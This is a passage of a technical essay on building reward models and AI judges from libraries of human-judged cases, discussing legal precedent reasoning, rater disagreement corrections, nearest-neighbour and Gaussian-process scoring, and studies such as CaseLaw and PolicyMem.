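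People may also find it easier to agree on cases than on principles. Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (written in 1995; online version Sunstein, 2017) makes this argument about courts. People in a legal dispute often agree on the result, and on a narrow explanation for it, while disagreeing about the underlying principle. Caputo applies this to online services for children. One rater may want extra protections because children can't give meaningful consent, and another because parents should be in charge. Both reject the same chatbot reply, and only that shared verdict has to go into the library.

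This kind of agreement can be fragile, though. Suppose the next case involves a 15-year-old whose parents have said yes. The first rater still rejects the reply, but the second now accepts it. Because the original precedent was unanimous, a judge relying on it would be too confident about this very similar case. Storing both raters' reasons would at least let an overseer anticipate the disagreement.

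People can also agree on principles more readily than on cases. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, notes that people agree on abstractions such as freedom of speech despite deep disagreements about larger questions. Whether cases or principles will produce more agreement is therefore an open question for each subject.

A deeper objection is that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, and the cases themselves don't establish which similarities count. Sunstein concedes that reasoning by analogy needs some outside theory for that. Caputo recounts the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a father who takes off his hat in church to teach his son what to do. The boy can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy. In a case library, the embedding model determines which similarities count, without any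 vote on whether those are the right ones.

Expert dimensions partly address this objection, but Caputo argues that they leave out everyone who isn't an expert. In his alternative, the public first chooses principles. A language model then writes hard cases for each principle, and people who chose different principles judge the cases. The cases they agree on become fixed points for later decisions.

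However, the fixed points can change. Sunstein once listed *Roe v. Wade*, the American abortion ruling, as one, but the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Fixed points can also be biased from the start, since a library contains only the views of the people who were asked. Feng and colleagues drew their experts from the United States and Britain, and call for future workshops with people who know non-Western legal traditions.

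Gaps are also unavoidable. Caputo considers it infeasible to cover nearly every possible situation with examples, and Feng and colleagues expect to keep adding cases as questions without close precedents arise. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, add that AI systems could not yet make the complex value judgments that reasoning from precedent requires. That was their assessment rather than a test result, and models have improved since, but someone still has to judge the missing cases.

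Caputo favours a mixture of principles and judged cases, in which the cases spell out what the principles mean. That seems right for a reward model too. The rule field already links each case to a principle, and a judge can fall back on the principle when no precedent is close.

### When precedents conflict

Any large library will contain contradictions. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a collection of cases as inconsistent if two precedents give the same facts different outcomes. A new case can make a consistent collection inconsistent, so it makes sense to check each new case when it is added.

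Some conflicts are less obvious. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) describes three disputes over stolen trade secrets. In all three, the owner had taken security measures, and the product could be reverse-engineered.

- In Case 1, the owner had also told outsiders the secret. The owner won.
- In Case 2, the owner had told nobody, and the defendant had obtained the secret by deception. The owner lost.
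- In Case 3, the new one, the owner had told outsiders and the defendant had used deception.

Case 3 has the same facts as Case 1 plus the deception, so it is at least as strong for the owner, and the owner should win. But it also has the same facts as Case 2 plus the disclosure, so by the same reasoning the defendant should win, and the facts alone can't settle the case.

Common-law courts, which treat earlier rulings as binding, look at which court decided each case and when. A higher court's decisions bind lower courts, and when precedents conflict, the higher court's more recent decision prevails. If the same top court decided both old cases, Case 2 came later, and the court can overrule itself, then Case 2 overruled Case 1 and the defendant wins. In *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024), a precedent also loses its force if the court that decided it was unaware of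 a binding earlier one.

A developer can copy part of this system. A policy panel's ruling could outrank a crowd worker's rating, and a new panel ruling could replace an old one. But one crowd worker's rating should not overrule another's just because it is newer. When equally qualified raters disagree, the library should record the disagreement.

Courts can also decline to follow a precedent without overruling it by pointing to a relevant difference in the new case, which is called distinguishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates precedent in the strict sense, where a court follows an earlier decision because the cases are the same, from analogy, where the cases are only similar. Most retrieved cases will be analogies, so distinguishing them will be routine.

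According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a later court may not narrow a ruling in a way that implies the earlier case was wrongly decided. Suppose a precedent approves giving detailed dosing information to someone who says she is a nurse, and a 14-year-old then asks the same question. A judge can limit the precedent to adults, because the nurse's case still comes out the same way. Limiting it to people who prove they hold a licence would imply that the nurse, who only said she was one, should have been refused. That change would overrule the precedent, so it should be left to whoever has the authority to do that.

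### Choosing the cases

Random sampling from real traffic leaves rare kinds of request poorly covered. If a kind makes up one request in 1,000, a random library of 5,000 cases will contain about five examples of it. A scorer that uses the ten nearest cases must then take at least half from other kinds, however good its search is. The developer needs to set a minimum number of cases for each important kind and look for examples to meet it.

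The most informative cases come in pairs that differ in one decisive feature and have opposite verdicts. The variations in *Case Repositories* are a good source of such pairs. Suppose GPT-4 writes versions of a case in which the user is 12, 15, 17 and 19, and raters accept the reply only for the 19-year-old. The cases at 17 and 19 then show where the boundary lies more precisely than a hundred cases about 12-year-olds would.

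Verdicts should be reasonably balanced within each kind of case. If every stored case about medicines is a rejection, the library can't help recognise a good answer about medicines. The library also needs cases where the shorter answer was the right one, to counter the bias towards length.

Balancing can damage calibration, though. Suppose people would accept 90% of real responses of some kind, but the developer stores equal numbers of good and bad ones. A new case with five accepted and five rejected neighbours then scores 50%. If those neighbours tell us nothing else about the case, the score should be 90%. The developer can correct this by recording how much real traffic each stored case represents and weighting it accordingly. Here each accepted case should count nine times as much as a rejected one, which gives 45 against 5, or 90%. This correction isn't available for a truly novel kind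 of input, because nobody knows the real proportions.

Duplicates can do more harm than any of this. For example, a rater might approve an unsafe answer by mistake, and the library might contain ten copies of that record near six other cases correctly marked as rejections. If these 16 records are the nearest neighbours of a new unsafe answer, ten of the 16 labels repeat the same mistake.

- With all the copies, the vote is 10 to 6 for accepting, a score of 62.5%.
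- If the scorer reads only ten neighbours and the copies are the closest, the vote is 10 to 0 and the score is 100%.
- With one copy, the vote is 1 to 6 and the score falls to 14%.

Giving closer cases more weight wouldn't fix this, because every copy is equally close. The copies also make the area look well covered, so a distance-based novelty measure wouldn't detect the problem. Generated variations can cause the same problem if a developer copies the seed's verdict to all of them instead of having people judge each one.

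Deleting cases whose embeddings are nearly identical would remove many of the boundary pairs, which are nearly identical by design. It is safer to merge records only when they share a verdict and have no differences that matter, and to have a person review close pairs with opposite verdicts. One verdict may be wrong, or the pair may be the most useful in the library.

### When raters disagree

If ten raters judge the same case independently, the library should keep all ten judgments in a single record, because each adds evidence that a copy of another judgment would not. Storing only the majority verdict can make the library's scores overconfident. Suppose a new case has five neighbours, and six of ten raters accepted each one. The score is 60% if the library uses all the judgments, but 100% if it uses only majority verdicts, because all five neighbours then count as acceptances.

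An average rating isn't enough because it doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. On a scale of 1 to 5, ten ratings of 3 have the same average as five 1s and five 5s, but the first set suggests a mediocre answer and the second a controversial one. A percentage also isn't enough without the number of raters. Three acceptances out of five and 60 out of 100 are both 60%, but the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 with 100.

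Some apparent disagreement between raters comes from how they use the scale. If one rater's scores average 70 out of 100 and another's average 50 on similar cases, a score of 65 is slightly below average for the first rater but well above average for the second.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this without retraining the reward model. The method models each rater's score as:

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset + noise

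The slope measures how much a rater stretches or compresses the scale, and the offset measures how generous they are. With only a few ratings per person, estimates of both are unreliable, so PEBS shrinks them towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate.

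Suppose τ² for the offset is 100 and a rater appears to score 20 points above average. If V is also 100, the weight is 0.5 and PEBS uses an offset of +10. With four times as many ratings, V drops to 25, the weight rises to 0.8 and the offset becomes +16.

Raj tested this on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations scored from 0 to 100. Using one slope and offset for everyone gave a root mean squared error of 25.52 points in predicting a rater's held-out scores. Fitting each rater separately reduced the error to 23.73, or to 23.33 with PEBS, which adds the pull towards the average. PEBS therefore reduced the error by 8.58%, mostly because of the offset, which reduced it by 7.46% on its own. When Raj fitted the correction on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, the gain was still 7.55%, so raters' habits seem fairly stable.

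The gain is useful but modest, since predictions are still off by about 23 points. PEBS beats the single correction only with about five or more ratings per person, and it made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It pulls estimates for people with few ratings hardest towards the average, which is a problem if they come from groups that the dataset already underrepresents. Demographics were no substitute for a rater's own ratings, since only gender, out of six characteristics, had a detectable effect, and it explained under 2% of the variation in offsets.

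The gain from PEBS was only 0.47% on MultiPref, where the labels are ordered categories rather than points on a continuous scale. The 1-to-5 ratings in *Case Repositories* are also ordered categories, so the PRISM result may not hold for them. In a separate test on coherence ratings, PEBS more than doubled the error with two of four base models.

The correction doesn't change the order of responses for any one rater, as long as the slope is positive, and accuracy on PRISM comparisons was 68.34% with or without it. Building a case library would require applying the correction in reverse, to convert different people's ratings to a common scale before pooling them. That could change which cases count as good, because different people rated different cases. Raj did not test this use.

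Correcting scores can also remove real differences of opinion. A rater who gives low scores may be using the scale differently or may have higher standards, and Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values rather than noise. The library should therefore keep the raw rating and the rater's identifier next to any corrected score, so that a later developer can undo the correction.

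## Scoring a new case from its nearest neighbours

The simplest way to use a case library is to average the verdicts on the stored cases most like the new one. After retrieving the k closest precedents, the judge computes

s = (sum of wᵢyᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if people approved neighbour i and 0 if they rejected it. The weight wᵢ shrinks as the neighbour gets farther from the new case. With equal weights, s is the share of the neighbours that people approved. If several raters judged each case, yᵢ can be the share who approved.

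A common weight is w = exp(−d/h), where d is the distance (often 1 minus the cosine) and h is a distance scale that sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The score can depend heavily on h. Suppose the three nearest cases are at distances 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and people approved only the closest.

| Distance scale h | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14, 0.002, 0.00005 | 0.98 |
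| 0.2 | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.90, 0.74, 0.61 | 0.40 |

Depending on h, the same three precedents can give anything from near-certain approval to a mild rejection. A developer should therefore choose h by testing on held-out judged cases, using a measure that penalises overconfidence.

Choosing k means trading off noise against relevance. If people would approve 80% of answers of a certain kind, the approval rate among five random examples is typically off by about 18 percentage points. With 50 examples the typical error is only 6 points, but the 50th neighbour may be about something else. A larger library eases the trade-off because it has more cases close to the new one.

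The weights show exactly how much each past case counts towards a score. In the middle row of the table, the closest case supplies 67% of the total weight, so an overseer can see which case to check first.

### When every neighbour is far away

Suppose the five nearest cases are four approvals and one rejection. The score is 0.8 whether all five are at distance 0.1 or all five are at distance 0.9, because the smaller weights at 0.9 shrink the numerator and denominator by the same factor. A developer who reads the score as a confidence would trust both verdicts equally, though the one at distance 0.9 has no relevant precedents.

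One fix is to add an imaginary case, or pseudo-case, with a label of 0.5 and a weight of 1:

s = (sum of wᵢyᵢ + 0.5) / (sum of wᵢ + 1)

With h = 0.2, each neighbour has a weight of 0.61 at distance 0.1 and 0.011 at distance 0.9, so the scores become 0.73 and 0.52. The pseudo-case also lowers the well-supported score slightly, but less so as close precedents accumulate. With 50 neighbours at distance 0.1, 40 of them approvals, the score is 0.79.

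A score of 0.52 is still ambiguous because the nearby precedents could be evenly divided or there could be none nearby. The total weight distinguishes the two, since it is 3.03 in the near case and 0.06 in the far one. A developer should report it with the score as a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

This problem occurs in real systems. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested kNNGuard, a safety filter that stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples and weights the 13 nearest by inverse distance. It computes one score from a language model's hidden states and another from sentence embeddings, and favours whichever is farther from 0.5. If the distance to every neighbour grows by the same factor, neither the scores nor this measure of confidence changes.

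Ronchetti built the library from inputs of up to 256 tokens, then tested inputs of over 1,000 tokens. With one of the two language models, the average distance to the 13 neighbours rose from 0.71 to 0.87, but the formula cancelled out most of that increase. On the task of spotting answers that a source passage doesn't support, the hidden-state score's AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.598. (AUROC is the chance of ranking a random bad input above a random good one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) Ronchetti measured ranking and not calibration, so we don't know how overconfident the filter became.

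A separate library of longer examples improved detection of harmful content much more than detection of unsupported answers. Averaged over the two models, the hidden-state AUROC on long inputs rose from 0.554 to 0.722 for harmful content and from 0.556 to 0.607 for unsupported answers.

Using the distance directly avoids the cancellation, but then the judge's treatment of distant cases matters. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) scores a query by its average distance to the nearest stored harmful queries and filters out those closer than a cut-off. Because the library contains only harmful queries, a harmful query of an unfamiliar kind would look safe, whereas adding a pseudo-case at 0.5 would make it look uncertain.

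### Comparisons and Gaussian processes

Most preference data consist of comparisons, which don't fit the formula directly, because a winning answer can be bad and a losing one good.

A developer could instead store each comparison as a single case and look for stored pairs that resemble the new pair, A and B. Storing every pair in both orders ensures that swapping the two answers flips the verdict. Finding enough matches is hard because both answers have to be similar. If one stored answer in 100 is close to A, one in 100 is close to B, and these matches are independent, only about one pair in 10,000 matches both.

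A Gaussian process makes better use of comparisons. It infers a hidden score for every answer and assumes that similar answers have similar scores. A kernel function, such as exp(−θ × squared distance), sets how strongly two scores are related, and θ controls how fast that relation weakens with distance. If answer A beats answer B, the estimated scores of A and answers like it rise, while those of B and its neighbours fall.

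The uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In the simplest case, a single stored answer has a measured score of 1, with a noise variance of 0.1. Before the measurement, every score has mean 0 and variance 1. If the kernel gives a correlation of c between a new answer and the stored one, the new answer's estimated score is c/1.1 and its variance is 1 − c²/1.1.

- For a close answer with c = 0.9, the estimate is 0.82 and the variance is 0.26.
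- For a distant answer with c = 0.1, the estimate is 0.09 and the variance is 0.99, almost the same as before the measurement.

For comparisons, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, work with the probability

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / sqrt(2σ² + g)), where g = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, used here in place of the sigmoid. μ is the estimated score, σ measures noise in people's answers, and g is the uncertainty about the difference between the two scores. More uncertainty moves the probability towards 50%, as in the Gaussian-process reward model described earlier.

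The covariance in g creates a problem for pairs like the proof with one sign flipped. Their embeddings are nearly identical, so the model gives them nearly equal scores. The two scores also share almost all of their uncertainty, which cancels when they are compared and leaves g close to zero. The model then predicts 50% with almost no epistemic uncertainty, as if raters were divided, when any mathematician would pick the correct proof.

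The Bayesian linear head described earlier is a Gaussian process whose kernel is a plain dot product. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses this form to predict rewards from language-model embeddings.

Gaussian-process rewards have a longer history in robotics. Bıyık and colleagues had ten people teach a robot a version of mini-golf. Each person assigned different scores to eight targets, kept the scores hidden from the robot, and then compared pairs of shots. The model used only each shot's speed and angle. After 15 comparisons, the Gaussian process predicted people's choices with an accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for a linear model. The linear model was at a disadvantage because its highest-scoring shot is always at an extreme of speed or angle.

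The gain also depended on how the comparisons were chosen. Both of those models selected the comparisons likely to be most informative, while a Gaussian process given random comparisons also reached only 0.62. Each person answered just five test questions, so each method's accuracy is based on 50 answers.

It's hard to know how much of this carries over to text. Bıyık and colleagues assumed a small number of features because Gaussian processes take a lot of computation with many, and a text embedding has hundreds. An exact version for 50,000 comparisons would also need a covariance matrix for as many as 100,000 answers, which has 10 billion entries. Modern hardware can handle that, but 50,000 comparisons cover a space of 768 features far more sparsely than 15 cover a space of two.

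### Mixing neighbours with a trained head

A developer who already has a reward head can combine it with the neighbours:

combined score = λ × neighbour score + (1 − λ) × head's score

If the neighbours give 0.9, the head gives 0.6 and λ is 0.25, the combined score is 0.675. Statisticians call this kind of mixture semi-parametric.

The best evidence on when this method helps comes from nearest-neighbour language models, which use the same formula to predict the next word. They store millions of passages, each with the word that followed it, and look up the passages most like the current one. They then mix the prediction these passages give with an ordinary language model's prediction. Researchers score these models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

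Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* that much of the benefit of retrieval can come from near-copies. On Wikipedia articles, retrieval cut perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. When they removed stored passages that shared eight or more consecutive words with the test text, perplexity fell only to 18.05, so about three quarters of the gain disappeared. On books, about 85% of the gain survived the same filter. Retrieval can therefore help without near-copies, but how much depends on the material.

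Retrieval helped most when the closest passage was very similar to the current text. Drozdov and colleagues therefore sorted predictions into 32 groups by that similarity and gave each group its own λ, which lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 16.12 to 15.50. With near-copies removed, perplexity fell only from 18.05 to 18.03. Novel inputs have no near-copies, so an adaptive λ may do little for accuracy on them.

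The pseudo-case formula is a mixture with an adaptive λ. If W is the total weight of the neighbours, then λ = W / (W + 1), and the constant 0.5 replaces the head's score. In the earlier example, λ is 0.75 when the neighbours are near and 0.05 when they are far.

Replacing the 0.5 with the head's score can undo the benefit for calibration. Suppose the neighbours give 0.8 and the head gives 0.95. The combined score is 0.84 when the precedents are close and 0.94 when they are distant, so confidence rises as the evidence gets weaker. If the head trained on the same cases, it is also extrapolating when the precedents are distant. A head whose confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs would be safer. Alternatively, the developer could keep some weight on 0.5.

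Part of the gain from mixing may not come from retrieval. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, replaced the stored passages with a second trained output layer that took a different internal representation of the text as input. This recovered about 55% of the gain. A fair test of a mixed reward model should therefore include a mixture of two trained heads as a control.

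Xu, Alon and Neubig also show why a model shouldn't rely on neighbours alone. If the correct next word doesn't follow any retrieved passage, its probability is zero and perplexity is infinite. A reward model has the same problem when all its neighbours agree, because its confidence is then exactly 1. Mixing in a head's prediction or adding a pseudo-case prevents this.

Retrieval may also work less well on text that a model wrote. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that retrieval improved predictions for only 42% of tokens, though by enough to improve the average. Human evaluators preferred passages generated with retrieval 49% of the time and those generated without it 51% of the time. As the passages got longer, uncertainty also grew faster in the neighbours' predictions than in the base model's. These were small models predicting words, but a reward model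 also has to judge machine-written answers, including ones that become less like its precedents during training.

### CaseLaw

Language-model reward models that score a case purely from its neighbours' labels are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. *Relic* (2025) retrieves similar judged examples but puts them in a reward model's prompt. *Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (2026) uses a kernel to average rewards, but over successive rounds of training instead of over similar cases.

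The fullest test of neighbour voting comes from content moderation. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system developed at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It evaluates people's posts rather than a chatbot's answers, but it works like a nearest-neighbour reward model.

1. **Extraction.** A language model called NoteCap turns each post, including its images and video, into a structured record. The record has six to eight suspicious passages in the original wording, a summary of the main claim, a topic, a subtopic and a type of expression.
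2. **Retrieval.** An embedding model encodes the record, and the system finds the 16 closest cases in a library of 40,000.
3. **Qualification.** Each stored case has its own similarity threshold and gets a vote only if the new post meets it. Cases with subtle or implicit signs of risk have higher thresholds.
4. **Voting.** The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties.
5. **Referral.** If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person.

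The thresholds exclude distant neighbours, so a post unlike anything in the library gets no verdict, whereas plain averaging would still produce one. But one qualifying case is enough for a verdict, and a single vote counts as much as 16 unanimous ones.

Lu and colleagues set the 40,000 thresholds using 5,000 validation posts. Each validation post retrieves 16 cases, so each case is retrieved for only two posts on average, and many thresholds must be based on very little evidence. This doesn't seem to have hurt the results much, since CaseLaw did about as well on safe posts in the test set as in the validation set.

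#### Results before and after a policy change

The benchmark has 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which twenty moderators labelled safe, low, medium or high risk. A simulated policy change then exempted some posts, such as factual ones about one person that don't generalise to a whole gender. This changed the labels of 10,000 posts. CaseLaw adapted through edits to the affected cases in its library, with no change to its models.

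The table gives average precision and recall over the four levels. Precision is how often a label is correct when it is given, and recall is how often it is given when it is correct.

| Method | Original policy (precision / recall) | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that reads retrieved examples | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
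| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Language model shown examples with the old labels | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% |
| Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | 58.8% / 58.8% | 50.3% / 50.1% |
| Language model given only the policy | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

CaseLaw's lead over Class-RAG grows from about 5 points to about 17, but the comparison may not be fair. The fourth method kept its old labels by design. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they used the new labels in Class-RAG's library or the fine-tuned model's training data.

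Both models seem to have kept giving the same answers after the change, because their recall is about what that would produce. Class-RAG was right on about 78.6% of posts before the change. With the same answers, it would be right just as often on the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same, which contributes 62.9 points. On the other 20%, its right answers would become wrong and at best all its mistakes would become right, adding at most 4.3 points. Its recall should then be between 63% and 67%, and it was 66.1%. The same calculation for the fine-tuned model gives 61% to 66%, and its recall was 65.6%. This estimate is rough, because it treats average recall as accuracy and assumes that mistakes were equally common in both groups of posts.

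The larger gap is therefore probably due to the new labels, which makes it weak evidence about voting. The lead of about five points under the original policy is the better comparison. CaseLaw does show that editing labels is enough to move a system to a new policy, but Class-RAG's library is editable too, so this advantage isn't unique to voting.

The edits also take human work. If the changed posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 library cases needed new labels. Lu and colleagues propose using embedding and keyword search to find affected cases, which moderators would then check, but they don't report how many cases such a search would miss.

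#### What the ablations add

The extractor matters more than any other part of the system. On a balanced set of 2,000 safe and unsafe posts, average precision was 66.7% when the embedding model read the raw posts, 73.5% when it read summaries and 86.7% when it read NoteCap's records. Guessing would give 50%. Lu and colleagues call CaseLaw training-free. Its policy can be updated without training, but NoteCap first had to be trained on 100,000 annotated posts. Few developers would have that many annotated examples for a reward model, though a strong general language model might work nearly as well. With GPT-6.1-sol as the extractor, precision on safe posts was 80.0%, compared with 85.3% with NoteCap.

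General models were less consistent than NoteCap. When GPT-6.1-sol processed the same posts five times, the five closest cases changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. They never changed with NoteCap, so an overseer who reruns a verdict will see the same precedents.

The library's size and composition also had large effects. The main measure here is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number.

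| Change to the library | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 40,000 balanced cases without near-duplicates | 83.8% |
| 20,000 cases | 78.4% |
| 5,000 cases | 72.3% |
| 1,000 cases | 64.0% |
| Most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest | 69.3% |
| Three quarters of the cases in near-duplicate groups | 69.5% |

F1 was still rising at 40,000 cases, so a few hundred may be too few, especially since this library covers only one subject. The damage from duplicates fits the earlier example in which ten copies of one mistake outvoted six correct cases. Imbalance hurt the worst-served label most, cutting its recall from 76.6% to 51.4%.

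Using 16 voting neighbours instead of four raised precision on safe posts from 77% to 85% and recall from 76% to 88%. Increasing the number further to 24 changed these figures by at most two points.

With 16 neighbours, the study of voting depth gives a precision of 85% and a recall of 82% for unsafe posts, while the study of extractors gives 96.3% and 94.9%. The gap probably arises because only the extractor study merged the three risk levels, so that labelling a medium-risk post as high-risk counted as correct. The voting-depth figures are close to the average of the three levels in the main results (84.3% and 82.4%), where that mistake counts as an error. Lu and colleagues describe both sets of figures as merged, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits well. If a quarter of the test posts are safe, as in the balanced library, the main results imply a merged recall of about 95%,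 close to the extractor study's figure. The extractor study also used the validation posts used to set the thresholds, but merging alone seems to account for the gap.

#### No measure of confidence

Lu and colleagues did not measure calibration. When they write about calibrating thresholds, they mean choosing cut-offs. CaseLaw outputs a label. Nobody has tested whether a vote of 12 to 4 is right more often than one of 9 to 7, or how often either is right.

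The paper also defines the share of posts that the system decides without a person, but doesn't report it. Referred posts count as misses in the recall figures, so the share referred to a person can't be very large. If the four levels are equally common, it was at most about 16% under the original policy. The referral rule comes with no guarantee about the error rate on the posts that the system decides itself.

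The main results also don't show how CaseLaw handles novel inputs, because the test posts came from the same collection as the library. CaseLaw also beat the other methods on a dataset of unsafe image prompts and on comments from three Reddit communities, which is evidence that it works on other subjects. But a fair test on novel inputs would use one subject's library to judge another's posts.

### Storing policies instead of cases

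Storing policies is another way to keep a judge's knowledge outside a single set of weights. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) uses a trained network to turn each written policy into a small set of directions in an embedding space, and each prompt and answer into a vector of length 1 in the same space. The match between a policy and a vector is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the policy's directions. For example, if a policy covers the first two of three directions and an answer has the vector (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), the match is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72.

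The system computes its safe or unsafe verdict only from these match values and gives the policies with the highest values as its explanation. An overseer can therefore see which rule an answer may have broken, but not how people applied that rule in a similar case.

PolicyMem's best version averaged an F1 of 0.887 at detecting unsafe answers across five benchmarks, compared with 0.863 for the strongest trained safety classifier and 0.669 for Class-RAG. But Class-RAG was the strongest competitor in CaseLaw's tests, so its results seem to depend heavily on the data and the implementation. Neither paper tested the other's system, so these figures can't rank PolicyMem against CaseLaw.

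PolicyMem's main advantage over a case library is that it can start from a written rule. When Bei and colleagues added a new set of policies without any judged examples, detection reached 92% of its fully trained level. Identifying which policy an answer broke was much harder and took about 50 examples per policy to reach 93% of the fully trained level. However, learning from those examples changes the shared network and can affect old policies. After a series of such updates, F1 on earlier policies fell by an average of 1.6%. In a case library, by contrast, changing a label affects only the verdicts in which that case votes.

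The match values also measure novelty poorly. An answer that is harmful in a way no policy covers matches no policy, just as a harmless answer does, so it could look safe. Bei and colleagues don't report calibration in their main results.

### When the nearest cases are the wrong ones

A cut-off or a pseudo-case limits the damage from distant neighbours, but a subtler problem remains at the edge of the library. A neighbour score always lies between the lowest and highest labels it averages. Suppose three answers recommend 100, 200 and 300 milligrams of a drug, and raters score them 5, 4 and 3. If a new answer recommends 3,000 milligrams, the trend suggests the lowest possible rating, but an average of the neighbours' ratings can't be below 3.

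Distances also become less informative when an embedding has many dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically within 0.04 of zero. If the library held 40,000 random directions, the nearest one to a new case would be about 0.85 away, compared with an average of 1. Real embeddings have much more structure than this, or retrieval wouldn't work, but the contrast can still be small. In Ronchetti's test, the distance rose only from 0.71 for short, familiar inputs to 0.87 for long, unfamiliar ones.

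A distance scale that suits one embedding model can therefore be useless with another. With h = 0.2 and a pseudo-case, 13 unanimous approvals give a score of 0.64 at a distance of 0.71 and 0.57 at 0.87, so the judge would be unsure even when all the neighbours agree. A developer can better gauge what counts as far by measuring how far library cases usually are from their own nearest neighbours.

Some stored cases, known as hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many new cases. The average squared distance from a stored case to all new cases equals the spread of the new cases around their centre plus the stored case's own squared distance from that centre. Stored cases near the centre are therefore closer to the new cases on average, and a bland, general answer could easily end up there. With k = 16 and 40,000 stored cases, a typical case should appear in 0.04% of searches. One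 that appears in 4% has 100 times the usual influence, and so does any mistake in its label. Hubs are easy to find by counting appearances, and a higher threshold of the kind CaseLaw uses would limit how often they affect a score.

The most serious failure occurs when the embedding captures the topic but misses the detail that decides the case, as in the flipped-sign proof. The same could happen with "This dose is safe for a toddler" and "This dose is not safe for a toddler". Each would then retrieve the other as a precedent, and the small distance between them would make the wrong verdict look well supported. Correcting for distance cannot fix this, because the distance itself is misleading.

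Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested how well similarity separates safe answers from unsafe ones when the topic is held fixed, using two human-labelled datasets with safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts. Scoring each answer by its similarity to the average safe answer gave an AUROC between 0.457 and 0.545 across four embedding models, close to chance. Scoring along the direction from the average unsafe answer to the average safe answer raised this to between 0.588 and 0.738. This supports the earlier advice to store both approvals and rejections for each kind of case.

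A trained linear classifier did better still on the same embeddings, with an AUROC between 0.632 and 0.843. The embeddings evidently contain information about safety that plain similarity doesn't use. Kadadekar compared answers with averages rather than with their nearest cases, so a neighbour vote might do better than similarity to an average did. Still, the result favours the trained classifier, which can learn to ignore the topic. A nearest-neighbour judge needs another way to ignore it, such as training the embedding so that cases with the same verdict lie close together.

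The text and instructions given to the embedding model also matter. Ronchetti's sentence embeddings could not detect unsupported answers even on short inputs (AUROC about 0.52). Hidden states from a language model that had read the passage, question and answer, along with an instruction to check the answer, reached 0.99. The short examples in the library all came from one dataset, so quirks of that dataset may have raised this score. Even so, a developer building a nearest-neighbour judge should start with hidden states from a model that has read the whole case and the question it has to answer.

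## Giving retrieved cases to a judging model

A nearest-neighbour score uses only the labels of the retrieved cases. In the second design, a judging model reads both the text and the labels of the closest precedents in its prompt, alongside the new case, and gives the verdict.

A judging model that reads the retrieved cases could solve two problems that averaging can't. It may detect the flipped sign in the proof, which the embedding doesn't capture, and it can give the 3,000-milligram dose from the earlier example a lower rating than any precedent has. It can also use the reasons stored with the precedents, which a vote doesn't use.

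The drawback of a judging model is that, unlike a weighted vote, it doesn't use a formula to calculate the verdict from the precedents. It may follow a precedent, misread it or ignore it, and you can't tell which from the verdict alone.

### Judged cases and factual documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) puts retrieved text into a model's prompt. This text is usually a factual document, such as a statute or a medical guideline, which gives a judge different information from a precedent. For a question about a toddler's fever, a prescribing guide gives the maximum dose, while a precedent might show that raters rejected an answer because it didn't ask for the child's weight. The guide doesn't contain the raters' standard, and the precedent may contain an outdated dose.

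*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models to judge answers against documents. Each question comes with ten passages from a guide to criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. In half the versions of a question, one passage contains the answer, and the reward model has to prefer answers that the passages support. In the other half, no passage contains the answer, and the reward model has to prefer responses that decline to answer.

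Ministral-8B picked the better response 59.3% of the time before this training and 84.9% after the best version of it. Most of the gain depended on removing a length bias. Refusals are often much shorter than answers, so length can indicate which response is better. Training on the original legal comparisons raised accuracy only to 61.9%. After Franzone and colleagues rewrote responses to make their lengths more similar, the legal comparisons alone raised it to 81.8%.

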